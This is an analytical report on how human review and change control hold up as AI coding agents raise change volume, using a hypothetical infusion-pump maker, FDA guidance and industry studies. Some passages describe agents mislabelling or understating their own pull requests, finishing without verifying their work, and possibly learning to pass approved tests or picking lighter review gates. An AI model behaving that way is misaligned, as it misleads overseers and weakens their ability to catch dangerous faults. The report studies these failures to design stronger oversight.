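Going from 32 to 38 changes a day adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the delay, because spare capacity shrinks from eight changes a day to two. At 40, reviewers have no spare capacity to make up the time they lose when the queue is empty. Above 40, the backlog keeps growing. If pull requests rose by 150%, as Demirer and colleagues estimate for teams that adopt AI coding tools, the company would go from 32 a day to 80, and the backlog would grow by 40 changes a day.

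The model assumes that changes arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and that review times vary, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It treats all the reviewers as one fast reviewer, assumes nobody withdraws a change, and gives long-run averages. An engineer who starts ten agents at once breaks the first assumption, and the bunched arrivals lengthen delays. If changes arrived at equal intervals and every review took 12 minutes, 40 a day would cause no queue. With four separate reviewers who can each handle ten changes a day, the mean delay still rises steeply near full capacity, from about 0.17 of a day at 32 arrivals a day to 0.55 at 38.

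The least realistic assumption is that reviewers keep working at the same pace. Reviewers who see 19 changes waiting may spend six minutes on each instead of 12, which doubles their capacity and clears the queue. A manager who tracks only the delay will think the problem is solved.

As real teams use more AI, they seem to get both longer review queues and less review. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. At high use, the median wait for a first review was 156.6% longer and the median time in review was 441.5% longer. Teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed. In Faros' newer 12-month data, published in *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), the increase in unreviewed merges was 76.3%. These are relative increases, so a team that used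 to merge 100 unreviewed changes would now merge 131, or 176 by the newer figure.

Unfinished work is also accumulating among customers of CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing software. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that activity on unmerged branches rose 40% between the first quarter and August, while most teams shipped no faster. Builds of the main branch became more reliable over the same period, so worse code alone doesn't explain the backlog.

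### Do reviewers keep paying attention?

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code. Of these 105 people, 61% also said they often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agents request these approvals while they are still working, for example before running a destructive command, reading a file of passwords or changing production settings.

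Careful code review is therefore a poor predictor of how carefully someone reviews an agent's requests. A single approved command can delete a database and leave no trace in the code. The most worrying result for a device maker concerns the 65 surveyed developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. They reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

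Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file side by side or line by line, less often approved destructive commands and changes to production configuration. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The pump company could likewise have an agent's permission request show exactly which settings or records the agent would change.

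The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and "close review" may mean different things to different people. It can be reasonable to glance at a request to open a documentation page and approve it. A single survey also can't show whether attention fades over time.

According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop after weeks of false ones. Amazon instead gives each agent its own identity and limited permissions, and holds the person who deployed it responsible for what it does.

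Brandwine argues from experience and analogy, not from measurements of approval quality. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that its customers could run far more of them without human checkpoints. But Wu and colleagues cite studies that support him, in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time and monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks.

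Someone reviewing a finished change can choose when to do it and has more to read than someone answering an agent's requests, but serious faults are rare in both kinds of review. If one change in 400 contains a dangerous fault and a reviewer reads ten changes a day, she will encounter such a fault about every eight weeks. In between, approving everything unread would have the same visible result as reading carefully, so her daily experience leads her to think that careful reading is unnecessary.

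The controlled evidence only partly bears on this. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure, but they were writing code, not reviewing it. The maintainers in METR's study did review code, and their verdicts on human-written solutions were inconsistent, even though they were presumably trying to be careful because they were in a study. Neither result shows whether someone's fortieth review of the day is worse than the first.

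A company can measure how workload affects its own reviewers by planting known faults in a few changes at random times and recording which ones they catch on busy and quiet days. It would need to mark these changes in the pipeline so that none can be released. If reviewers catch 80% of planted faults when ten changes are waiting but only 50% when 40 are, then 40 waiting changes are more than they can review reliably.

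### Outside approval and failure rates

Even an attentive approver may be the wrong person to judge a change. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, studied approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that decides which changes may go ahead). *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in DORA's 2019 research, such approval made software delivery slower and less effective. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production.

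An earlier analysis in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used survey data from 2014 to 2017 and reached a similar result. As quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the book found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but was not correlated with the failure rate. A passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

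DORA's explanation is that a slow process encourages teams to release many changes together. More can go wrong in a large release, and the part that failed is harder to find. The survey data supported this. If the pump company's board meets every two weeks, it will decide on hundreds of changes at each meeting, and its members may never have seen the rounding function.

These findings are correlations based on people's answers about their own teams. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that many items have respondents rate how strongly they agree with a statement about the main application they work on. Octopus Deploy mentions that some companies set up boards after a series of failed deployments. If unreliable companies are more likely to have boards, a board that lowers a high failure rate to the average will look useless in a survey. The data give good reason to doubt that outside approval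 helps much, but they don't establish that it is worse than having none.

Boards seem to reject very few changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design. Some boards rejected no changes in 2019. Teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is failing. But a board that rejects nothing should be able to show what teams corrected because of it.

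Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better system availability. But sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not correlated with better availability or a lower failure rate. The problem may therefore be blanket board review more than change control itself.

DORA also supports independent review. It recommends that a colleague review each change during development, which satisfies segregation of duties, and that automated tests run early and continuously. High-risk changes should get extra scrutiny. FDA likewise advises independent review.

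DORA's research on AI-assisted development suggests that this system of checks is under strain. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI use was still associated with less stable delivery in DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 respondents. Throughput had improved, as Harvey (2025) also reports in *DORA 2025*. DORA attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes reaching teams that lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. DORA changed how it measured the effect that year, according to TechTarget, so the size of the improvement over 2024 is hard to judge.

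A DORA report on the return on investment in AI followed in May 2026. In its model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). The post also mentions a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, but this matches Faros' number almost exactly and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

### Incidents linked to AI-written code

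Three companies have published widely quoted figures on what happens after AI-written code is released. For New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology leaders. Of these, 94% rated AI-generated code better than human code at review, while 78% reported more production incidents. 62% said their teams often or always trust AI code enough to ship it without line-by-line checks.

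Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it.

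Faros used records from development tools rather than opinions. In its March 2026 analysis, teams with high AI use had 242.7% more incidents per pull request and 57.9% more per month. In the newer data, the increases were 14.5% per pull request and 125.4% per month.

All three companies sell products related to their findings. New Relic sells monitoring software and calls the gap between review and production a "strategic opening" for such products. Undo's tools help engineers find out why a program failed. Faros sells a platform for managing AI coding and argues that companies should fix the problem at the point where agents write code, which is where its product is meant to help. These commercial interests probably affected which questions the companies asked and which results they put first, but they don't make the answers false.

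The figures also don't show that AI-written code causes more failures than human code. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that neither New Relic nor Faros connects a reviewed change with its later failure. Incidents may rise simply because there are more changes. An organisation with thousands of changes in six months would probably also have at least one incident from human-written code, so the 81% means little without a comparison.

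Faros' March figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by only 58%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that developers merged 16.2% more of them. The measures probably cover different teams, since Faros includes any measure with data from at least six companies. The newer figures are more consistent. Roughly twice as many merges, each slightly more likely to be associated with an incident, would produce about the reported monthly increase. This suggests that most of the extra incidents come from the greater number of merges.

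Faros and DORA disagree on whether good engineering practices protect a company. DORA found in its surveys that strong foundations help teams benefit from AI. Faros found the same deterioration in teams with mature practices as in others, and argues that surveys capture how productive people feel rather than what happens later. Records are better evidence of incidents than opinions are, but Faros compares different periods in a team's life, so a new product, a reorganisation or better incident reporting could also have changed the numbers.

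A stronger test would randomly assign similar changes to different depths of review, then record who reviewed each change, for how long, and whether it later failed. A company could run this test on low-risk changes without endangering anyone.

### Failures that averages hide

Device makers can reasonably reply to the DORA findings that approval is only one part of their gates. In the rounding example, the impact analysis and the tests had a better chance of catching the fault than approval of the request did. A survey that compares kinds of approval can't measure the value of those other steps.

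Change control for medical devices also covers changes that ordinary code review misses. In November 2025, a change to database permissions at the internet company Cloudflare produced a file too large for its software to handle, causing an outage of nearly six hours. paddo lists it with failures at Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub in which configuration, data or automation triggered a hidden software defect. Reviewing more pull requests would not have stopped the triggering changes, because they didn't go through pull requests.

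Average failure rates also count a misspelled label the same as a fatal overdose. Suppose the pump company makes 1,000 changes a year and 50 of them fail, one in a way that could kill a patient. If a more careful review catches only that one, the failure rate falls from 5.0% to 4.9%. Survey respondents would not notice the difference, but the review would have been worth doing.

The same argument makes it hard to show that approval works. If the benefit is too small to appear in averages, device makers can't use averages as evidence for it, and FDA's recall figures don't compare companies with and without an approval step. The case for human approval of dangerous changes rests mainly on the severity of the harm and on specific faults that reviewers have caught. A company should keep a record of those faults, including what the reviewer noticed and which earlier check missed it.

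Delay can also hurt patients. A correction for an overdose fault shouldn't have to wait behind 19 other changes. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency, because people are most tempted to use an emergency route that skips the checks when a mistake would be most dangerous.

The company also has more control over this queue than a hospital has over its emergency room. It can stop its agents from submitting more work once a set number of changes is waiting. It can limit the size of each change, as Faros recommends, and match the depth of review to the risk. AI reviewers can do some of the reviews, although they make some of the same errors as the agents they check. If the people who understand the dose limit can carefully read ten changes a day, the company should plan for about eight so that they have time to spare when a ward reports a fault.

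## How strict should the gate be for a given change?

If the people who understand the dose limit can carefully read only about ten changes a day, the company has to decide which changes they read. The safety classes in IEC 62304 are too coarse for this because they put nearly all of the pump's software in class C, so the company needs a way to rate each change by what could go wrong.

### FDA's test for process risk

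FDA has a risk test for the software that manufacturers use to make devices and run their quality systems, such as a program that orders parts. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026) rates each feature of a program separately. A feature poses a high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Under this test, the manufacturer has to consider every reasonably foreseeable failure, even an unlikely one such as a power cut. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't cover the software inside a device, but a company could apply the same test to any change at a gate.

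The amount of evidence depends on the process risk. If the risk is high, the manufacturer might write step-by-step test cases with expected results and keep a detailed report. If it is lower, a tester can explore the feature without a script and write a summary. In one of FDA's examples, a tester briefly tries out a spreadsheet that graphs manufacturing faults, finds that a number field accepts text, adds a rule to prevent this and tests again. In another, the help menu of a data analysis program needs no testing beyond the usual checks on the supplier and the installation.

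Two further examples concern a program that automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In one factory, a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them. If the program delivers the wrong ones, that person should reject them, so the manufacturer rates the feature as an intermediate risk. In the other factory, the program also checks the materials. The wrong ones could then end up in a finished device, so the manufacturer rates the feature as a high risk.

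The ordering code could be identical in both factories, but its risk depends on what happens to its mistakes. Removing a human check therefore raises the risk of every step before it. Suppose the pump company supplies hospitals with a starting list of drug limits, which an agent updates and a pharmacist checks after each update. If the company replaces the pharmacist with an AI reviewer, it should reassess the risk of these updates and ask for more evidence, even though neither the agent nor the list has changed.

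FDA generally considers software a high process risk if it decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review, but generally not if it automates change control. A pipeline that delivers an agent's change to a reviewer therefore looks less risky than one that approves the change on its own.

The stock-ordering example assumes that the qualified person would notice the wrong materials. Removing the pharmacist's review lets through ten times as many bad updates if she catches 90% of them, but only 1.25 times as many if she catches 20%. In the second case, the process was already dangerous with her review in place. A company should therefore find out what share of faults a reviewer catches before using the review to justify a lower rating.

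### Kang's three tiers

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes rules that a program could apply to every coding task. Kang wrote them for banks, but other regulated industries could use them with their own list of regulated functions. The rules need four inputs:

| Input | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Does the code affect a function for which the regulator requires human oversight? | Strategic, non-strategic |
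| Customer proximity | How directly does it affect customers? | Direct, indirect, internal |
| Reversibility | Can the company roll it back without harm to customers? | Irreversible, partial, full |
| Data sensitivity | What data does the work involve? | Personal, business, public |

The program goes through the rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. A strategic task goes to tier 1.
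2. A task that directly affects customers goes to tier 2.
3. A task that indirectly affects customers goes to tier 2 if it involves personal data or is irreversible.
4. If the program's confidence in the inputs is below a set threshold, the task goes to tier 1.
5. If the code is linked to a strategic function, the task goes to tier 1 for a direct link and tier 2 for a longer chain.
6. Anything else goes to tier 3.

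In tier 1, the strictest, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code, then reviews the evidence and authorises the release. In tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code by itself, and a person approves only the release. In tier 3, the change goes live automatically if it passes its tests, and people step in only if monitoring finds a problem.

The pump company would list the dose limit as a strategic function and count nurses and patients as customers. Three of its changes would come out like this:

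| Change | Regulatory impact | Customer proximity | Reversibility | Data | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a drug's maximum rate | Strategic | Direct | Irreversible | Business | 1 |
| Show the flow rate to one decimal place | Non-strategic | Direct | Full | Business | 2 |
| Retry failed downloads in the test pipeline | Non-strategic | Internal | Full | Public | 3 |

The tiers for the drug limit and the test pipeline seem right. The display change goes to tier 2 because nurses see the screen, and the program stops there, before it reaches rule 5. But if the agent edits the shared rounding function, the change has a direct link to the dose-limit check, and rule 5 would have sent it to tier 1. The same edit made for an internal tool would have gone to tier 1.

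The confidence check in rule 4 has the same problem. Kang states that uncertain cases always go to a stricter tier and that increasing any of the risks never reduces oversight, but the rules as printed guarantee neither. Suppose the program can't determine whether an internal reporting tool handles patient data. Its confidence is low, so a change to the tool goes to tier 1. If the company later opens the tool to hospitals, rule 2 applies first and the same uncertain change drops to tier 2.

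A company can fix this by applying all the rules and taking the strictest result, but no rule covers an internal change that can't be undone. Suppose an agent writes a script that permanently deletes old pump logs to save space. The task is internal and non-strategic, so if the program's confidence is high and it finds no link to a strategic function, the script runs without approval. The company may then be unable to investigate an overdose. FDA's test would probably catch this, since a foreseeable failure of the script could hide a safety problem. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates whole agents instead of single changes, scores reversibility separately from how many people a failure could affect.

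Kang estimates that the three tiers would preserve 84–97% of the speed of agents working without oversight. Nobody measured this. The figure is a weighted average of assumptions, and the central case looks like this:

0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% ≈ 91%

Each product multiplies the assumed share of tasks in a tier by the assumed speed in that tier, in the order 3, 2, 1. The result is high mainly because Kang assumes 70% of the work is internal. A pump company might have 50% of its tasks in tier 1, 30% in tier 2 and 20% in tier 3, and the same speeds would then give 73%. The strictest-result repair would lower the figure further by moving more tasks into tier 1.

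### How many clean deployments are enough?

Kang lets a company move a type of task to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, provided there were no anomalies, reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and the compliance department agrees. An anomaly or a security incident immediately moves the task type to a stricter tier.

Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence. If each deployment fails independently with probability p, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

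p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a type of task that fails one time in seven could plausibly produce such a record. Lower failure rates take far more deployments to establish:

| Clean deployments, no failures | Highest failure rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the company chose the 20 deployments in advance. If the count restarts after each failure, even a bad process will eventually qualify. A type of task that fails one time in ten would take about 72 deployments, on average, to reach 20 clean ones in a row. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) warns about this kind of error, where results are checked repeatedly with a method designed for a single check.

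The record is also reliable only if the company would have noticed a failure, but the rounding fault went unnoticed for three months. If the company upgrades the agent's model halfway through, some of the 20 deployments are evidence about a different agent.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes without a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. One of Meta's agents works from stored instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. Each job must qualify separately by going 60 days without a production incident, having few reverts or rejections by people, and reaching a minimum number of merged changes. Even then, every change must pass fixed safety rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and an AI reviewer. Each job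 also has a daily limit.

Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted RADAR's changes at a third the rate of other changes, and that production incidents were a fiftieth as common. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. A company that let its easiest changes skip human review would see fewer incidents among them even if the automated checks did nothing.

Meta also relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety didn't suffer, but readers can't check this because they give only overall rates, not rates before and after the threshold changed. The results support automatic approval for routine changes at a company with Meta's testing and monitoring, but a pump maker can't learn much from them about changes to dose limits.

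### Autonomy that an agent can earn and lose

Kang's tiers depend mainly on the task. Khan and K S, who measured how often a coding agent finishes without checking its work, propose levels that depend on the agent's record:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Apply every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approve its steps | A record of which edits succeeded, and of how often work ends unchecked |
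| L2 | Finish work without approval at each step | Review only unverified or disputed results | Every claim verified or flagged, and no leaked passwords |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | Audit samples | Exact versions for every hand-off, and a high share of verified claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | Set the policy and review audits | Signed records of origin, independent tests of the results, and a log that can be replayed |

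An agent holds a separate level for each class of task, so it could have L4 for help pages and L1 for the dose limit. It loses a level automatically if its results for that class get worse, for example after a model upgrade. These levels are a better basis for trust than a single count of clean deployments because they also reflect how the agent worked.

So far the levels are only a proposal. For L3, Khan and K S suggest that at least 95% of an agent's claims to have completed a task should be verified, compared with 42% in the sessions they studied. Their prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent that ran its tests after every edit and failed them all would get a perfect score. They list this as one of the first things to fix.

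In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a similar scheme in which an agent can't promote itself. Promotion requires evidence of competence at a particular skill and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic. They point out that if reviewers rarely correct an agent, either the agent is good or the reviewers have stopped checking its work, and they recommend occasionally planting errors to find out which. Kang's limit of 5% rejections has this weakness, since a reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rejection rate of zero.

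An agent's good record should also count only for the kind of work and the environment it came from. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that results from a sandbox are specific to that environment, and that skill at analysis doesn't show that an agent can safely act alone. Similarly, 299 clean edits to help pages are almost no evidence about an agent's edits to the dose limit.

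No realistic track record is long enough to justify relaxing the gate for the most dangerous changes. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that software failures tend to be systematic, so ordinary statistics can't give their probability. If a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. The pump company should therefore let an agent's record relax the gate only for changes that can't seriously hurt anyone, and keep requiring human approval for changes to the dose limit regardless of the record.

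### Who classifies the change?

FDA leaves classification to the manufacturer, which has to document its reasons. Kang instead uses a program that looks up the task in a list of regulated functions and a map of how the code fits together. Kang recommends running the program in the background and comparing its answers with people's before its decisions take effect. The program can still fail if the list is wrong and the program's confidence is high. For example, if nobody has recorded that the limit check rounds its input, the program would treat the rounding function as harmless.

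An agent that classifies its own change also decides how closely people review it. Although the agent has just read the code, it could wrongly conclude that it changed only the display, and it would then choose the lighter gate.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The rate was highest for routine chores (4.0%) and for refactoring (3.5%), which reorganises code without changing what it does. A company would probably class both as low risk. In a sample of the inconsistent descriptions, 22% understated the scope of the change, and about 40% of those for refactoring changes did.

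Most descriptions were accurate, and today's agents may do better. The 1.7% is also a rough figure, because the automated measure behind it missed almost half of the mismatches in a test against human judgements, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. But even a small error rate matters here, because a mislabelled change may skip review by the person who would have noticed the wrong label.

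The pipeline should therefore classify the finished change from the code itself, including which files the change touches, what else uses the edited functions and which permissions it alters. If the agent says that a change is riskier than it looks, the company can send it to a stricter gate, but the agent should never be able to move a change to a lighter one. As with the approved tests, the agent should not be able to edit the classification rules or the list of regulated functions.

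An AI model can help with the sorting, but Lonkar advises against making one the only safeguard where a mistake would be unacceptable. For the pump, a fixed rule could send a named person any edit to the limit check or to any function the check calls.

### Small changes that add up

A company that rates each change separately can miss a risk even when every rating is correct. Suppose an agent makes three changes to the pump software over a week. It first adds a setting for the number of decimals the rounding function keeps, and leaves it at two. It then moves the setting to a configuration file. Neither change affects what the pump does. Finally, it changes the setting from two to one, which looks like a cosmetic one-character edit. Together, the three changes produce the fault that lets the pump exceed a drug's limit.

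Agents make this more likely because they can produce many small changes. The pipeline can compensate by grouping changes from the same request and rating the combined result before release. It should do the same for changes that touch the same function, since the changes two agents make for different requests could combine to produce the fault.

Gradual drift is harder to see. Suppose the pump sounds an alarm 10 seconds after a blockage, and an agent keeps adjusting the alarm to reduce false ones. The company treats any added delay of up to half a second as low risk. After 20 changes that each add half a second, all within the rule, the alarm takes 20 seconds.

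FDA addresses this in its rules on when a changed device needs a new submission. A manufacturer should assess simultaneous changes separately and together. After each change, it should compare the device with the version FDA last cleared, not with the version just before the change. If the pump company applied its half-second limit this way, the second change would already exceed it.

Lonkar applies the same idea in a statistical test for changes that agents make to themselves. A new version must improve on the current one in at least one chosen respect. It must also be no more than a set amount worse than a fixed earlier version at each ability the company wants to protect. The company can replace the fixed version only after a separate comparison, because the permitted losses could otherwise add up from one replacement to the next. Lonkar has tried the method only in a simulation, but a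 fixed comparison is easy to adopt. The pump company could run one on its alarm times and dose limits before every release.

Some problems that build up over many changes don't show up in such measurements. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, describes a search program that works well until a new requirement forces a complete rewrite. Every earlier version could have passed its tests. A company that lets small changes through automatically should therefore have someone periodically read the affected code as a whole, for instance after every 50 automatic changes to the same part of the program.

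## Can a class of changes be approved in advance?

Rating every change separately takes time, much of it spent on kinds of change the company has seen before. Device makers have the same problem with FDA. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, the agency had approved 1,678 devices through its route for high-risk products, and manufacturers had filed 53,315 applications to change them, or about 32 per device. Reviews are also slow. AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024 had waited a median of 162 days, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025).

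In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application to sell a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission. At a conference covered in *Experts*, an article by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, an FDA official explained that plans are optional and that the section covers all kinds of devices. The pump company could therefore propose one even though its pump contains no AI. FDA has concentrated on AI so far, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists PCCP guidance for devices in general among the documents it planned to finish that year.

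### What a plan contains

FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan include a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The December 2024 edition recommends the same three parts and explains them in detail.

In the description, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify and validate. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on more data, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients it had too little data on. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether all devices will get the same version, and whether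 a person or a program will carry out the update.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. Otherwise they could tune the model to those cases and get a good score without improving it.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers the work, such as a certain amount of new data.
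- Performance evaluation covers the tests, the statistical methods and the results the update must achieve. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one.
- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

The protocol should also state that the manufacturer will record any update that fails its evaluation and will not release it. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

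In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. This helps with small changes that add up, but only if the manufacturer anticipated them.

### What happens outside the plan

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan describes the change and whether its staff followed the protocol. If so, it documents the change and releases the update. If the plan doesn't describe the change, the manufacturer uses the usual rules to determine whether FDA has to review it. If the plan describes it but the staff departed from the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would normally require one.

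FDA's hypothetical examples show how strictly it applies this. In one, a manufacturer retrains its software for recommending ventilator settings as planned, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. In another, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the plan because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

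A departure from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission, so a manufacturer whose update misses a threshold can't simply lower it and proceed.

### A published example

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

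The update had to meet conditions for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software correctly rules out. IMVARIA had set these conditions in advance, and tested both versions on the same 300 patients:

| Measure | Condition | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
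| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Difference in sensitivity | Not worse by 10 points or more | | +3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Difference in specificity | Not worse by 10 points or more | | +1.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met all the conditions. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the study shows that the update is not much worse, not that it is better. A 10-point margin also allows a slightly worse update, so IMVARIA should compare later versions with the authorised one as well.

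The test reuses the 300 patients IMVARIA used to validate version 1, a weakness that a company writing its own rules for agents should avoid. Reuse saves the cost of a new study, but each time developers see results from the same cases, they learn something about how to pass. An agent that can run the approved tests without limit can learn in the same way.

Some weak spots are also not visible in the overall figures. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions identified only 11.8% of those with the disease. On the 137 thin-slice scans, the kind the software is intended for, version 2's specificity was 84.5%. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 76%, which is below the threshold. A plan should therefore specify which cases each threshold applies to.

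### How many manufacturers use plans?

Carvalho counted 53 devices with predetermined change control plans by the end of 2024, of which 15 were AI-enabled. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in 2024 alone (16.7%). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

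These counts conflict because a total of 15 devices through the end of 2024 can't include 28 from that year. Inconsistent records may partly explain this. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, examined 34 radiology devices with plans. For nine of them, FDA's database didn't match the device's public summary. The review also counted 170 devices with plans across all specialties, including devices without AI.

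Use of these plans seems to be growing. FDA cleared 22 of those 34 radiology devices in 2025. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* lists 12 authorisations that mention a plan, although at least one plan dates from an earlier clearance. But even by the highest estimate, only about one AI-enabled device in six had a plan in 2024, which is surprisingly few if a plan can save months of waiting. Dabek and colleagues suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. One may be that manufacturers often don't know their future changes well enough to write tests for them.

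Outsiders can see only part of these plans. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the public summaries covered all four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, how users will hear about updates, and the impact assessment. In the radiology review, summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness, and some scored zero. None gave measures for continuous monitoring or the conditions that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the summaries, so the full plans may contain this information, but a hospital cannot check.

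### Predetermined changes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. If the provider of a high-risk AI system makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, changes don't need a new assessment if the provider defined them during the first one and described them in its technical documentation.

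The Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. A company could write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and not know whether this counts, whereas FDA asks for the methods and the required results. Carvalho also criticises the definition of a substantial modification as vague, and notes that the Act requires the European Commission to produce guidelines on it.

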